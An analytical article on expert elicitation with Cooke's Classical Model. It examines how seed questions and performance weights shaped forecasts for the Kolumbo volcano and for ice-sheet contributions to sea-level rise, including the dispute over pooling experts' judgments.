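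The two model questions tested how people extrapolate. NAME is the UK Met Office's program for tracking gas and ash through the air. In a wind of 1 metre per second, it had predicted a cloud that was 60 kilometres wide at a distance of 50 kilometres and 120 kilometres wide at 130 kilometres. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the cloud was 13 kilometres wide at 50 kilometres, and the experts had to estimate its width at 130 kilometres. An expert who expected the width to double again would answer 26 kilometres, and then have to decide how far to trust that reasoning. Several targets required much the same skill. However, the correct answer was whatever NAME calculated, so an expert who answered for a real cloud could lose marks wherever the program is unrealistic. The Unzen seeds have this problem to a lesser degree, because researchers had inferred both quantities by fitting models to measurements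 of ground movement.

The dropped question was about sulphur dioxide from Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai. The published questionnaire marks it only as "excluded for ambiguities", but the wording has some likely sources of confusion. As a guide, the question gave 17 million tonnes of gas and ash together for one eruption, and 0.4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide alone for another. It then asked for the output in tonnes without saying whether to count all the gas or only what reached the upper atmosphere. An expert could know the published measurements and still give the wrong one. Dropping the question was reasonable, but it left no seed question about gas from a submarine eruption, although a third of the target questions were about gas.

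The three seed questions added at Pisa filled an obvious gap. None of the original 17 tested rock chemistry, although three target questions were about whether the next magma would be rhyolite or rhyodacite, andesite or dacite, or basalt. The experts were due to answer those targets again at Pisa. Cooke and Goossens wanted at least ten seeds for each subfield, so three are a weak test of expertise in rock chemistry. The experts had also heard a talk on Kolumbo's rock chemistry in May. The organisers already had provisional results from Santorini, so adding seeds gave them some scope to alter the weights after seeing those results, intentionally or not. Comparing the weights with and without the three additions would show how much this mattered.

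All 20 seeds were retrodictions, though the gap of more than five months between the workshops gave the panel a good opportunity for prediction seeds. In May the organisers could have asked how many earthquakes instruments would record near Kolumbo by the end of September, then scored the answers before the experts met again. Seeds could also have come from unpublished research. *Cascading events during the 1650 tsunamigenic eruption of Kolumbo volcano* (Karstens, Crutchley and colleagues, 2023), which reconstructs the eruption, was published a week after the Pisa workshop. If Karstens and colleagues had been willing to share a result in advance, the panel could have had a seed about the same eruption it was trying to reconstruct.

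### Matching seeds to targets

| Target | Closest seed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the plume, in 1650 and next time | Highest cloud at Tambora before 1815 | Same quantity, but from a volcano on land |
| Chance of waves above 1, 5 and 10 metres on Santorini | Run-up on Mango Island in 2022 | The seed asks for a height, the target for the chance of exceeding one |
| Chance that an eruption causes a major tsunami | Share of volcanic tsunamis due to submarine eruptions | The seed starts from tsunamis, the target from eruptions |
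| Make-up of the gas at the vent and its concentration on Santorini | Daily sulphur dioxide from Stromboli; width of the cloud in NAME | Neither seed asks for a composition or a concentration |
| Chance of a pyroclastic flow and how far it would run | Temperature of the deposits at Mount St Helens | Same phenomenon, different property |
| Chance that major unrest ends without an eruption | Share of sound episodes at Kick 'em Jenny with visible signs | An eruption can go unseen under water |
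| Chance of an eruption within 30 years | None | |
| Where the next eruption will break out | None | |

The seeds for plume height and tsunami run-up are about as close to the panel's target questions as one could hope for with a volcano like this. Experts who know how high past plumes rose, and how uncertain such estimates are, have an advantage in judging how high Kolumbo's would rise. The Hunga Tonga seed also involved an eruption from shallow water, although Mango Island is 75 kilometres from that volcano, ten times as far as Santorini is from Kolumbo.

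The seed question on the causes of tsunamis matches the target less closely than it seems to. Suppose that submarine eruptions directly caused 30 of the 100 tsunamis in a catalogue. If there were 60 submarine eruptions, half of them caused a tsunami, but if there were 3,000, only 1% did. An expert who knew every entry in the catalogue might still not know what share of eruptions cause a tsunami, and the target depends entirely on that share.

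None of the 19 seeds was about a target quantity at Kolumbo itself. The seeds from Kolumbo or Santorini covered earthquake counts, crystals and the spread of chemical measurements, none of which was a target, and the seeds that did cover a target quantity came from other volcanoes. All 19 were therefore adjacent seeds by Hanea and Nane's strict definition, but domain seeds by Quigley and colleagues' broad one.

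The obvious seed question for the chance of an eruption within 30 years would be how often similar volcanoes erupted over some past period, but the answer would be too unreliable to be much use for scoring experts. Most of what submarine volcanoes produce is out of reach on the seafloor, which leaves their eruptive histories very uncertain, as oceanbites explains in *Double Trouble for Greek Volcanoes Kolumbo and Santorini*.

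### Measured quantities and probabilities

Experts had to give the probability of an event for 34 of the 64 target questions and for none of the seed questions. The answers to four seed questions were percentages, but these were shares of something that researchers had already counted or measured.

The Montserrat panel had met the same difficulty, since one outcome cannot confirm or refute a range of probabilities. For the chance of a major tsunami in the next eruption of Kolumbo's main cone, the weighted pool gave a median of 57% and a 90% range from 19% to 92%. If analysts counted a tsunami as 100% and no tsunami as 0%, either outcome would fall outside that range. The usual score would therefore penalise almost any expert who admitted to being unsure. The Montserrat organisers could average a different score over many forecasts, but Kolumbo erupts far too rarely for that.

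A range around a probability does make sense if the probability stands for a frequency, such as the share of comparable eruptions that cause a tsunami. Organisers can use such frequencies as seeds when the records are good enough. Fukashi Maeno's worldwide database of submarine eruptions was a promising source. While discussing the 1650 eruption, the panel searched it and found that eruptions with reported pyroclastic flows had mostly occurred in water no deeper than about 100 metres. Before showing anyone the data, the organisers could have asked the experts what percentage of the shallow eruptions in the database had produced such flows. That question would have required the same kind of judgment as the target questions on pyroclastic flows, and the organisers could have scored the answers with the Classical Model.

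The panel's best-known result shows what can go wrong without such a check. *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field* reports a median probability of 0.75% for an eruption within 30 years, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 14%. *Mean and percentile values of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation* (Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same median and upper end but a lower end of 0.0095%. This lower figure is probably the panel's actual answer, because the table comes directly from the elicitation software and the equal-weight pool's lower end was even smaller. The range would then run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7.

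The median is also a poor guide to how likely the panel thought an eruption was. Someone who gives even odds that the true chance is 0.1% or 10% should act as if it were about 5%, the mean of the two. In the panel's distribution, the 5% of the weight above 14.4% adds at least 0.72 percentage points to the mean, and the 45% between 0.75% and 14.4% adds at least 0.34 points. The mean is therefore at least about 1.1%, and roughly 3% if the weight is spread smoothly on a logarithmic scale. The mean of 0.62% in the published table must be some other kind of average, presumably one taken on that scale.

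At Pisa the organisers asked a similar question in a different form, which was how long it would be until the main cone next erupted. The weighted answers were 26 years at the 5th percentile, 515 at the 50th and 21,100 at the 95th. A 5th percentile of 26 years implies a chance slightly above 5% that the main cone will erupt within 30 years. That is about seven times the median chance the panel gave for the whole volcanic field, which includes the main cone. The gap is smaller if one uses the panel's mean for the field, roughly 3%, instead of its median. Some of the gap may also be due to the wording, since the question asked for the "likely" interval, and the experts had had five months to change their minds. Still, the form of the question largely determines whether an official hears "less than 1%" or "more than 5%", and no seed question tested the experts on either form.

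The answers about gas conflicted in a similar way. The weighted pool gave a median of 58% for an eruption that sends out a dense current of volcanic gas, but only 20% for a release of carbon dioxide during an eruption. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that these are almost the same question, because most of the gas would be carbon dioxide, and conclude that neither median deserves much confidence.

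### What the weights changed

Performance weighting had a modest effect on most answers. Across the 34 targets that asked for the probability of an event, the average width of the 90% range fell from 59 percentage points with equal weights to 53 with performance weights. The performance-weighted range was narrower for 25 targets, wider for eight and about the same for one. On average, the equal-weight ranges were about 11% wider, compared with 34% on the Great Lakes panel. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe the two weightings as agreeing well or broadly for most targets, but for a few the difference would matter to a planner.

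| Target | Equal weights: median (90% range) | Performance weights: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption within 30 years | 0.68% (0.005–18%) | 0.75% (0.009–14%) |
| Length of the next eruption, in days | 48 (0.7–1,050) | 10 (0.6–373) |
| Volume of the next main-cone eruption, in cubic km | 0.97 (0.02–5.0) | 0.50 (0.01–3.9) |
| Chance of a pyroclastic flow beyond 1 km in 1650 | 30% (6–83%) | 48% (10–79%) |
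| Chance that a gas current travels beyond 7 km | 30% (4–63%) | 17% (2–48%) |
| Chance of a wave of at least 10 m on Santorini | 13% (1–57%) | 7% (2–30%) |

The two pools' estimates of the eruption's length differ by more than a month. The organisers' commentary links equal weights with a peak near 10 days and performance weights with one near 100, but in the table the equal-weight median is the longer one, so the labels may be switched in one of the documents. The gas estimate matters because 7 kilometres is roughly the distance to Santorini. Performance weights cut the median chance of gas travelling that far by almost half, although only three of the scored questions used to set those weights concerned gas.

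Weighting also reduced the influence of a minority view about the 1650 eruption. Most experts thought it had begun with a lava dome, while five favoured an explosive start. The lower end of the range for a dome was 6% with equal weights and 30% with performance weights. None of the seed questions covered how eruptions begin, so the five experts' scores are weak evidence that they were wrong, though they may well have been.

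Known physics or chemistry offers a partial check on the answers to a few target questions, including those about the gas released in 1650. The panel thought hydrogen sulphide made up less than 1% of the gas, excluding water vapour, so the averages for carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide should add up to close to 100%. Bevilacqua and colleagues report that they added up to 96% with equal weights but only about 82% with performance weights. The means in their table give 95% and 88%, a smaller gap in the same direction. The researchers suspect that some experts misunderstood the problem, "especially" those with the highest weights. The experts who did best on the seed questions seem to have done worse than their colleagues here, on a subject that the seed questions barely covered.

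Plume height gave a more encouraging result. A well-known formula relates plume height to the rate at which magma comes out. A few experts gave pairs of answers that did not fit the formula, but the pooled averages for 1650 did. The organisers take this as evidence that the group did better than most of its members. The evidence is fairly weak, because many of the experts knew the formula and could have used it to work out one answer from the other. It also supports pooling in general more than it supports these weights, since the two pools largely agreed on both quantities.

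### Measuring agreement between experts

Pooling can hide the difference between a group that shares one uncertain view and a group that has split into camps. Bevilacqua and colleagues therefore introduced a Conformity Score, in two versions, to rank the targets by how far the experts agreed. They explain one version in *Krippendorff’s alpha formulation in the calculation of Conformity Score 1* (2025). For each target they divide the range of answers into ten bins and count how many experts placed their 5th percentile in each bin, then do the same for the 50th and 95th. Two answers in bins h and k count as agreeing to the degree

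$$w(h,k)=1-\left(\frac{h-k}{9}\right)^2$$

which is 1 for the same bin and 0 for bins at opposite ends. The score is then

$$\alpha=1-\frac{1-p_a}{1-p_e}$$

where p_a is the average agreement between experts on the same percentile, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if the answers for all three percentiles were mixed together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

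Their worked example uses 13 experts' estimates of the total volume of magma in 1650. Seven experts placed their 5th percentile in the second bin, and the medians fell between the second and sixth bins. The 95th percentiles were much more scattered, from the third bin to the tenth. The formula gives these counts a score of about 0.51. Each expert's 5th percentile has to be lower than their 95th, which creates some apparent agreement on every target, so this score doesn't mean the experts were halfway to a consensus. The score is more useful for ranking targets than for judging one on its own.

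The organisers suggest that officials can use the rankings to see which targets the panel knows well and where knowledge is lacking. The rankings are more reliable for finding gaps. For example, four experts gave non-overlapping ranges for the volume of a possible carbon dioxide release, so at least three of them must be wrong. High agreement proves much less, since experts can share a mistake. For the height of the next plume and the length of the eruption's most violent phase, the panel gave much the same answers as for 1650, and the organisers infer that the 1650 eruption strongly influenced the experts. If the next eruption is different, they could all be wrong. Seed questions are supposed to expose such shared overconfidence, which a measure of agreement cannot do. De’ Michieli Vitturi, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) have since added an agreement index to ELICIPY, the software they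 used for the panel, so future organisers can easily report both agreement and performance on seed questions.

### The earthquakes of 2025

In early 2025 a long swarm of earthquakes struck the seabed near Santorini. Thousands of people left the island, but no eruption followed. The organisers had calculated their final results in November 2023, so the panel made its forecasts before the swarm began.

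The swarm bears most directly on the question about false alarms. The organisers had asked for the probability that the next major unrest at Kolumbo would *not* lead to an eruption within six months. The weighted median was 62% and the equal-weight median 53%. If the swarm counts as major unrest, the weighted answer has a Brier score, the measure the Montserrat team used, of 0.14 and the equal-weight answer 0.22. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. The weighted answer therefore did best, but a single event is not enough to show that its weights were good.

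The swarm may not even count as "major unrest" at Kolumbo. The questionnaire left the group to discuss what that term would mean, and the earthquakes affected a wider area than the volcano. Some experts filling in the long questionnaire may also have overlooked the "not" in the question, as the organisers apparently did. In their commentary, Bevilacqua and colleagues take the answers to mean that unrest would more likely than not lead to an eruption, the opposite of what the medians imply for the question as printed.

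The swarm could not test the forecasts of plumes, gas clouds and eruption size, because they apply only if the volcano erupts. It also barely tested the 30-year probability. If the eruption rate is constant, a volcano with a 0.75% chance of erupting within 30 years has a 99.9% chance of not erupting in the first three. If the 30-year chance is 14%, the top of the panel's range, the chance of no eruption in the first three years is still about 98%.

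## The first ice-sheet panel: four seed questions, 2010 to 2012

The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets hold enough ice to raise the world's seas by about 65 metres. Only a small part of it could melt by 2100, but in 2010 nobody could calculate reliably how small. Ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts and when glaciers carry ice into the sea. Climate modellers can handle surface melting, which depends mainly on air temperature, fairly well. Glacier flow depends on ocean temperatures and on the floating ice shelves that hold the glaciers back. Neighbouring glaciers may respond quite differently to the same conditions, and parts of West Antarctica may have thresholds beyond which retreat is irreversible. Continent-wide measurements began only in 1992, so modellers had a short record to test against. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise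 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but this left out rapid changes in ice flow.

The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber tried to fill the gap by polling other specialists. Willy Aspinall, who had helped bring the Classical Model to Montserrat, analysed their answers. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) report inviting 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of those answered again in 2012. Both rounds had the same eleven main questions, with separate answers for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The most important targets were the rates at which each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, in millimetres a year.

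Repeating the survey let the organisers check how stable the answers were. The pooled distributions for the total rate correlated at 0.988 between the two rounds, which Bamber and Aspinall take as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence, because two smooth curves that peak in the same place will correlate strongly even if their tails differ. The upper tail matters most to people who plan sea defences, and the upper estimate for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year between the rounds.

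### Four questions about recent ice loss

The survey also included questions about recent ice-sheet behaviour that scientists had measured. Four of these served as seeds, though Bamber and Aspinall acknowledge that more would have been desirable. They describe the four only in these general terms. Later writers quote an ice seed about the 2009/2010 balance of Iceland's glaciers, meaning the snow they gained minus the ice they lost. Iceland has no ice sheet, so that question does not fit the description and may come from a separate elicitation in late 2012.

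The four seed questions were closer in subject to the target questions than most seeds on the volcano panels were. They concerned the same ice sheets in earlier years, so if they were about ice loss, they were domain retrodictions. But leading experts in a small field had probably read the relevant measurements, and some may have helped make them. Bamber and Aspinall classed each expert as an observational scientist or a modeller, and the observational scientists presumably had an advantage on questions about recent observations, whether or not they were better at making predictions for 2100.

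The seeds also had what Bamber and Aspinall call "known bounds", which suggests that the measurements gave ranges instead of exact values. The Classical Model requires a single true value for each seed. An expert's accuracy score is 0.84 if two of the four true values fall above the expert's medians and two fall below, all inside the 90% ranges. If one of those values moves to the other side of the median, the score drops to 0.60. With so few seeds, a small uncertainty in one measurement can noticeably change an expert's weight.

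The larger problem is that four seeds can reveal little about an expert's calibration. Suppose one true value falls in each of an expert's four intervals. Half the values then lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, which looks like serious overconfidence. The relative information is 0.51, so the test quantity is 4.09 and the p-value about 0.25. With 16 seeds and four values in each interval, the relative information would be the same, but the test quantity would be 16.3 and the p-value about 0.001.

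The best possible score with four seeds is 0.84, so this expert would get about 30% as much weight as an equally informative colleague who achieved it. With 16 seeds, the expert would get about a thousandth of such a colleague's weight.

Scores based on four seeds can also rank experts in a strange order. An expert scores 0.25 if one value falls in each interval, but only 0.09 if all four fall inside the expert's 90% ranges and above the medians. The lower score might reflect a real tendency to guess low. But a perfectly calibrated expert has only about a 1% chance of getting one value in each interval, and an 8% chance of getting all four inside the ranges and on the same side of the medians.

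These p-values are rough, because the chi-square distribution is an approximation for large samples. Counting every way four values can fall into the intervals gives the overconfident expert an exact p-value of 0.21 instead of 0.25. Cooke cites a common rule of thumb that such a test needs at least five expected values in every interval, which analysts often relax to one, but four seeds give only 0.2 in each outer interval. Four seeds can still expose an extreme case, since an expert who misses three of them scores about 0.01 at best.

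### How much the weights mattered

For Greenland, the upper estimate depended heavily on how the experts were weighted. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, reports that in 2012 individual experts' 95th percentiles for Greenland's contribution to sea level by 2100 ran from 15 to 120 centimetres. The pooled 95th percentile was about 80 centimetres with equal weights and close to 30 with performance weights. A coastal engineer would plan differently for these two numbers, and the only reason to prefer the lower one was the experts' performance on four questions. Cooke also says the organisers had collected the performance data but had not yet published them.

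The weights also changed the answer to a question Bamber and Aspinall considered key, whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend or natural variability. With equal weights, the mean probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both rounds. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Bamber and Aspinall conclude that the experts were extremely uncertain, which seems right. The seeds give little reason to prefer either pool here, because they tested what experts knew about recent behaviour, and an expert could know how much ice Greenland had lost without knowing the cause.

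The jump from 34% to 50% may not mean much either. De Vries and van de Wal (2016) report in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall* that only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight. If those five had shared the weight equally, a single expert moving from 10% to 90% would have accounted for the whole 16-point rise in the pooled mean.

### From yearly rates to 84 centimetres

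Bamber and Aspinall's headline result is that the ice sheets would add a median of 29 centimetres to sea level between 2010 and 2100, with a 95th percentile of 84 centimetres. Adding glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater gave a range of 33 to 132 centimetres for the total rise. None of the experts had given an estimate of the total contribution from ice. They had given rates for 2100, which the organisers pooled with performance weights:

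| Ice sheet | 5th percentile (mm a year) | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.66 | 2.44 | 5.97 |
| West Antarctica | 0.19 | 1.56 | 16.94 |
| East Antarctica | −0.84 | 0.22 | 7.58 |

The organisers fitted a curve to each row and drew 10,000 random values from each curve, with assumed correlations between the ice sheets. The total rate in 2100 had a median of 5.4 millimetres a year and a 95th percentile of 17.6. They assumed the rate would increase linearly from 0.9 millimetres a year, the experts' estimate for the previous decade, and added up the yearly amounts.

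Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, two Dutch climate researchers, tested these steps. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, found that the median hardly depended on the choice of curve but the 95th percentile did. Bamber and Aspinall had used lognormal curves, which have a long upper tail. An ordinary lognormal curve allows only positive values, but East Antarctica may gain ice and lower the sea. The curve therefore needs an offset τ:

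$$Y=\tau+e^{X}$$

where Y is the rate and X follows a normal distribution. The offset is the lowest value that the curve allows. If L, M and U are the three pooled percentiles, the curve passes through all of them only when

$$(L-\tau)(U-\tau)=(M-\tau)^2$$

For West Antarctica this gives an offset of about 0.06, which rules out any rate below 0.06 millimetres a year. Nobody had asked the experts for such a minimum. De Vries and van de Wal got a 95th percentile of 117 centimetres for the total contribution with exact fits for all three ice sheets, and 70 centimetres with an offset of −3 for each.

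Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, reply that their software fitted the curves without anyone having to choose an offset. They accept that other choices are possible. However, the 2013 paper gives West Antarctica a 5% chance of exceeding 11 millimetres a year, while the experts' pooled answers give the same chance of exceeding 16.94 millimetres. The fitted curve apparently cut the experts' upper estimate by about a third, which would help explain why an exact fit gives a much higher total.

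The total also depends on the assumption that the rate increases in a straight line. De Vries and van de Wal point out that a slow start followed by faster growth would reduce the total, though they do not calculate by how much. If the increase in the rate grew with the square of the time since 2010, the same rates for 2100 would give a median of about 22 centimetres and a 95th percentile of about 58. A single question about the total rise by 2100 would have shown which path the experts had in mind. De Vries and van de Wal made this point again in 2016. It is probably their best criticism, and it would apply however many seed questions the organisers had used.

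### The dispute over consensus

De Vries and van de Wal also objected that pooling hid how much the experts disagreed, and that a few experts with very high estimates for Antarctica happened to have high weights. They proposed a "consensus distribution" that treats all experts as equals. For each ice sheet, they lined up the experts' 5th percentiles from lowest to highest and fitted a smooth curve through them, then did the same for the 50th and 95th. They drew a low, middle and high value from these curves, calculated the total rise they implied, and repeated this 10,000 times.

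The result is a range of views about each percentile. For the 95th percentile of the total ice contribution, the middle view was 53 centimetres, and half the views lay between 38 and 77. For the median, the middle view was 35 centimetres, slightly higher than Bamber and Aspinall's 29. These ranges are useful because they show officials that the experts disagree far more about the high end than about the low end.

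However, the 53 centimetres is roughly the middle of the experts' own 95th percentiles, so it does not replace the 84. The group as a whole may see more than a 5% chance of a larger contribution. If half the experts gave a 1% chance of more than 53 centimetres and the other half gave 15%, the equally weighted average would be 8%. De Vries and van de Wal conceded in 2016 that "consensus distribution" was perhaps not the right name.

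Bamber and colleagues attack the method on other grounds. They argue that it amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, and that this is a poor way to combine distributions. Suppose that one expert is sure of a rise between 0 and 10 centimetres, another is sure of 90 to 100, and both spread their probability evenly. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 45 to 55 centimetres, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities, as the Classical Model does, gives each of the original ranges a 50% chance. In general, if f and g are the two experts' probability densities at the same percentile, the density h of the averaged distribution there satisfies

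$$\frac{1}{h}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

This makes h the harmonic mean of f and g, which stays close to the smaller of the two. For densities of 0.01 and 0.99 it is only about 0.02, so one sceptical expert can nearly rule out a value that the other thinks likely. Bamber and colleagues scored averaged percentiles on the seed questions of 33 panels. The accuracy score was below 0.05 for 18 panels and below 0.001 for nine of those.

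That is good evidence against averaging percentiles, but their proof that de Vries and van de Wal had done so does not quite work. The proof treats the fitted curve as a single value for all the experts, and the best single value is the average. The actual curve runs through the experts' answers in order, so it keeps their spread. The 53 centimetres comes from the middle of that spread, which can be well below the average when a few answers are very high. The 33 panels therefore did not test de Vries and van de Wal's method, although its middle line has the same basic weakness of combining percentiles instead of probabilities.

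De Vries and van de Wal wrote in 2015 that the weights depended partly on how the experts rated their own expertise and confidence. Bamber and colleagues replied that the survey had collected these ratings but the analysis did not use them. In 2016 de Vries and van de Wal reported that they could not reproduce even the equal-weight results from the published answers, and suspected an error in the tables. But they took an equal-weight result to be the simple average of the experts' estimates, which need not match an average of their probabilities. This could explain why they could not reproduce the equal-weight results. It could also explain the mismatch in the performance-weighted results, if they calculated those the same way.

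### Validating experts instead of models

In their 2016 reply, Bamber and colleagues mainly argue that even if nobody can check the models against measurements, "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". They compare this to climate modelling, where researchers give more weight to models that reproduce past Arctic temperatures well, or drop the ones that do badly. They also cite cross-validation studies of other panels, in which performance weights usually did better than equal weights when tested on seed questions that were not used to set the weights.

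De Vries and van de Wal agree that validation is important and say they do not question the Classical Model itself. They object that five experts are too few to speak for a field. Five good judges could be better than 13 mixed ones, but it is hard to know whether these five were the good judges. De Vries and van de Wal also quote the supplement to the 2013 paper, where self-rated expertise on the seed items is described as "completely uncorrelated" with the weights. They take this to mean that confident experts do not necessarily score well, but with only four seeds, the weights depend so much on luck that a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

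The general case for testing experts therefore gives little support to this panel's weights. Four answers about recent years could identify an expert who was wildly overconfident about recent measurements, but they could not show who was best at judging whether West Antarctica would cross a threshold, which accounts for most of the upper tail of the panel's estimates. The comparison with climate models has the same limit, because a model that reproduces past temperatures may still fail when the ice behaves in a new way.

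The organisers had already taken steps to improve the test. In *Quantifying uncertainty on thin ice*, a comment in Resources on the 2013 paper, Cooke says that a follow-up elicitation the previous October had "greatly enhanced" the assessment of the experts' statistical accuracy. The *Ice Sheet Dynamics SEJ Summary* from Experts in Uncertainty describes a first study with European experts in 2010 and a second with American and European experts in 2012, and reports that uncertainty about this century's ice loss grew between the two studies.

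The charts in the 2016 reply may come from this second study. They cover 18 quantities for Greenland and West Antarctica, including some for the year 2200, whereas the 2013 paper describes eleven main questions with a focus on this century. If the accuracy scores also come from the second study, they are evidence about a different set of experts and seed questions, and cannot be used to defend the weights behind the 84 centimetres.

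## The second ice-sheet panel: sixteen seed questions, 2018

In early 2018 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall ran a second ice-sheet panel, this time with Roger Cooke and two climate researchers at American universities, Michael Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp. They used sixteen seed questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, give these results for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level since 2000:

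| Year | 2 °C of warming: median (90% range), cm | 5 °C of warming: median (90% range), cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1–27) | 12 (1–38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3–81) | 51 (7–178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5–231) | 130 (5–750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0–426) | 225 (14–988) |

Adding glaciers, warming seawater and changes in water stored on land raises the 95th percentile for sea-level rise by 2100 to 238 centimetres in the 5 °C case. The organisers concluded that coastal planners should consider rises of more than 2 metres this century.

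### Two workshops

Thirteen experts met in Washington on 25 and 26 January 2018, and nine met near London on 20 and 21 February. The organisers had invited nine others, but four could not come and five did not want to. Both groups answered the same questions, so the organisers could pool their answers.

The questions covered three processes for each ice sheet. Snowfall adds ice and lowers the sea, while melt runoff and the discharge of ice by glaciers raise it. The experts estimated the effect of each process on sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, in one scenario where warming levels off at 2 °C in 2100 and another where it levels off at 5 °C. Because the temperatures were fixed, nobody had to guess how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The organisers also asked for totals. With the first panel, they had asked for yearly rates and had to assume how those rates changed over time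 to calculate the totals.

The organisers assumed no melt runoff from East Antarctica, which left eight quantities, or 64 targets across the two scenarios and four dates. That is nearly twice the number of targets for which Hanea and Nane proposed their minimum of fifteen seeds.

Several experts misread the targets. One of the Europeans understood the three processes differently, and one of the Americans misinterpreted the baseline for measuring change. The organisers excluded both experts' answers, which left 20 experts. Another four had counted all the ice that glaciers would discharge. Where ice rests on ground below sea level, part of it already displaces seawater, so only the ice above the level at which it would float raises the sea. One of the four had a strong weight, and the organisers corrected that expert's Antarctic figures using an ice-sheet model. An expert could therefore score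 well on the seeds and still misunderstand the targets. The Kolumbo organisers suspected that some of their highest-weighted experts had done the same.

### What kind of seeds they were

In a briefing note of September 2017, which Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reprint in the paper's online supplement, the organisers said that seeds should preferably concern measurements due in the near future. Seeds could also involve "unfamiliar intersections of past data or literature". The note's only example, which the organisers attribute to the first study, is an adjacent retrodiction about the average balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010. Experts on Greenland's snowfall and melting have some basis for an answer, because the same two processes determine the balance of an Icelandic ice cap. The question is much less useful for testing judgment of how fast Antarctic glaciers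 will flow into the sea.

The paper does not list the sixteen seeds used in 2018, and the supplement's tables identify them only by number. The organisers refer readers who want the questions to an archive of workshop files, *Supporting data and files for PNAS paper* (2019). The organisers calculated provisional performance weights after the first day of each workshop and showed the experts the pooled results on the second, so they must already have had the answers to most or all of the seeds. The preferred kind of seed, a measurement still to come, can therefore have played little part in those weights. The seeds tested what the experts knew about existing data, though some of the data may have been unpublished or obscure.

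The organisers' choice of existing data matters because a few targets account for most of the panel's uncertainty. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the answers for 5 °C of warming. The 95th percentile for 2100 was 91 centimetres for West Antarctic discharge, 74 for Greenland runoff and 51 for East Antarctic discharge, and no other process exceeded 30. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, asked what lay behind these ranges. The main source of uncertainty for Greenland was how far the surface would darken and absorb more sunlight, and for West Antarctica it was whether floating ice shelves would keep holding back the glaciers behind them. The table below pairs the main targets with hypothetical seeds of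 the kind existing data allow.

| Target | A possible seed | What the seed would not test |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland runoff | Runoff in one recent summer | How much the surface will darken over decades of warming |
| West Antarctic discharge | Ice that one group of glaciers discharged in a recent year | Whether the ice shelves will break up |
| East Antarctic discharge | The same for an East Antarctic glacier | Whether large parts of the ice sheet will become unstable |
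| Snowfall on any ice sheet | Snowfall over one drainage basin in a recent year | How much more snow warmer air will bring |

All four possible seeds share a field and physical units with the targets, so they would count as domain seeds under Quigley and colleagues' broad definition. But each leaves out the part of the target that the experts found hardest to judge.

Seed questions that asked for predictions would have helped with Greenland. Bamber and colleagues noted in 2022 that Greenland lost a record amount of ice in 2019, more than double the average for 2003 to 2018, mainly because of exceptional runoff. An expert forecasting that loss in early 2018 would have needed a range wide enough to include a year unlike any in the record, and the target questions required much the same. The organisers would have had to wait almost two years for the answer. A forecast for the summer of 2018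 would have been more practical, because they could have added it to the score before they published.

### How the experts scored

Statistical accuracy varied by a factor of more than ten million, from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million, while informativeness on the seed questions varied by a factor of less than three. So accuracy mostly determined the weights, as usual. Eight of the 20 experts scored above 0.01 on accuracy, and six (30%) scored above 0.05. That is slightly better than usual. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that 140 of the 530 experts (26%) on 49 panels since 2006 scored above 0.05.

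Sixteen true values can fall into an expert's four intervals in only so many ways, so each published score reveals how many of them lay outside the expert's 90% ranges. These are the eight experts who received weight:

| Expert | Accuracy | True values outside the 90% ranges | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 of 16 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 14 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.28 | 11% |
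| 12 | 0.09 | 5 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 5 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 5 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 6 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 6 | 1.68 | 3% |

Passing the 0.01 cutoff meant only that an expert was not wildly overconfident. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss 1.6 questions on average. Seven of the eight missed at least four, so they were overconfident, though much less so than the lowest scorer, whose result corresponds to 12 misses. Expert 14 received the largest weight despite missing four. A calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 7% of the time, but the formula also depends on the medians, and expert 14's were perfectly balanced.

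The same reconstruction works for the pools. The equal-weight pool of all 20 experts had an accuracy of 0.13, compared with 0.63 for the performance-weighted pool of eight. The equal-weight pool's 90% ranges contained all sixteen true values, while the weighted pool's contained fifteen. The equal-weight pool scored lower on accuracy mainly because eleven of the true values lay on the same side of its medians. Its ranges were also wider, with an informativeness of 0.55 against 0.76 for the weighted pool. On these seeds the weighted pool was better centred and more precise, but its outer limits were no more reliable, and coastal planners depend most on the upper limit.

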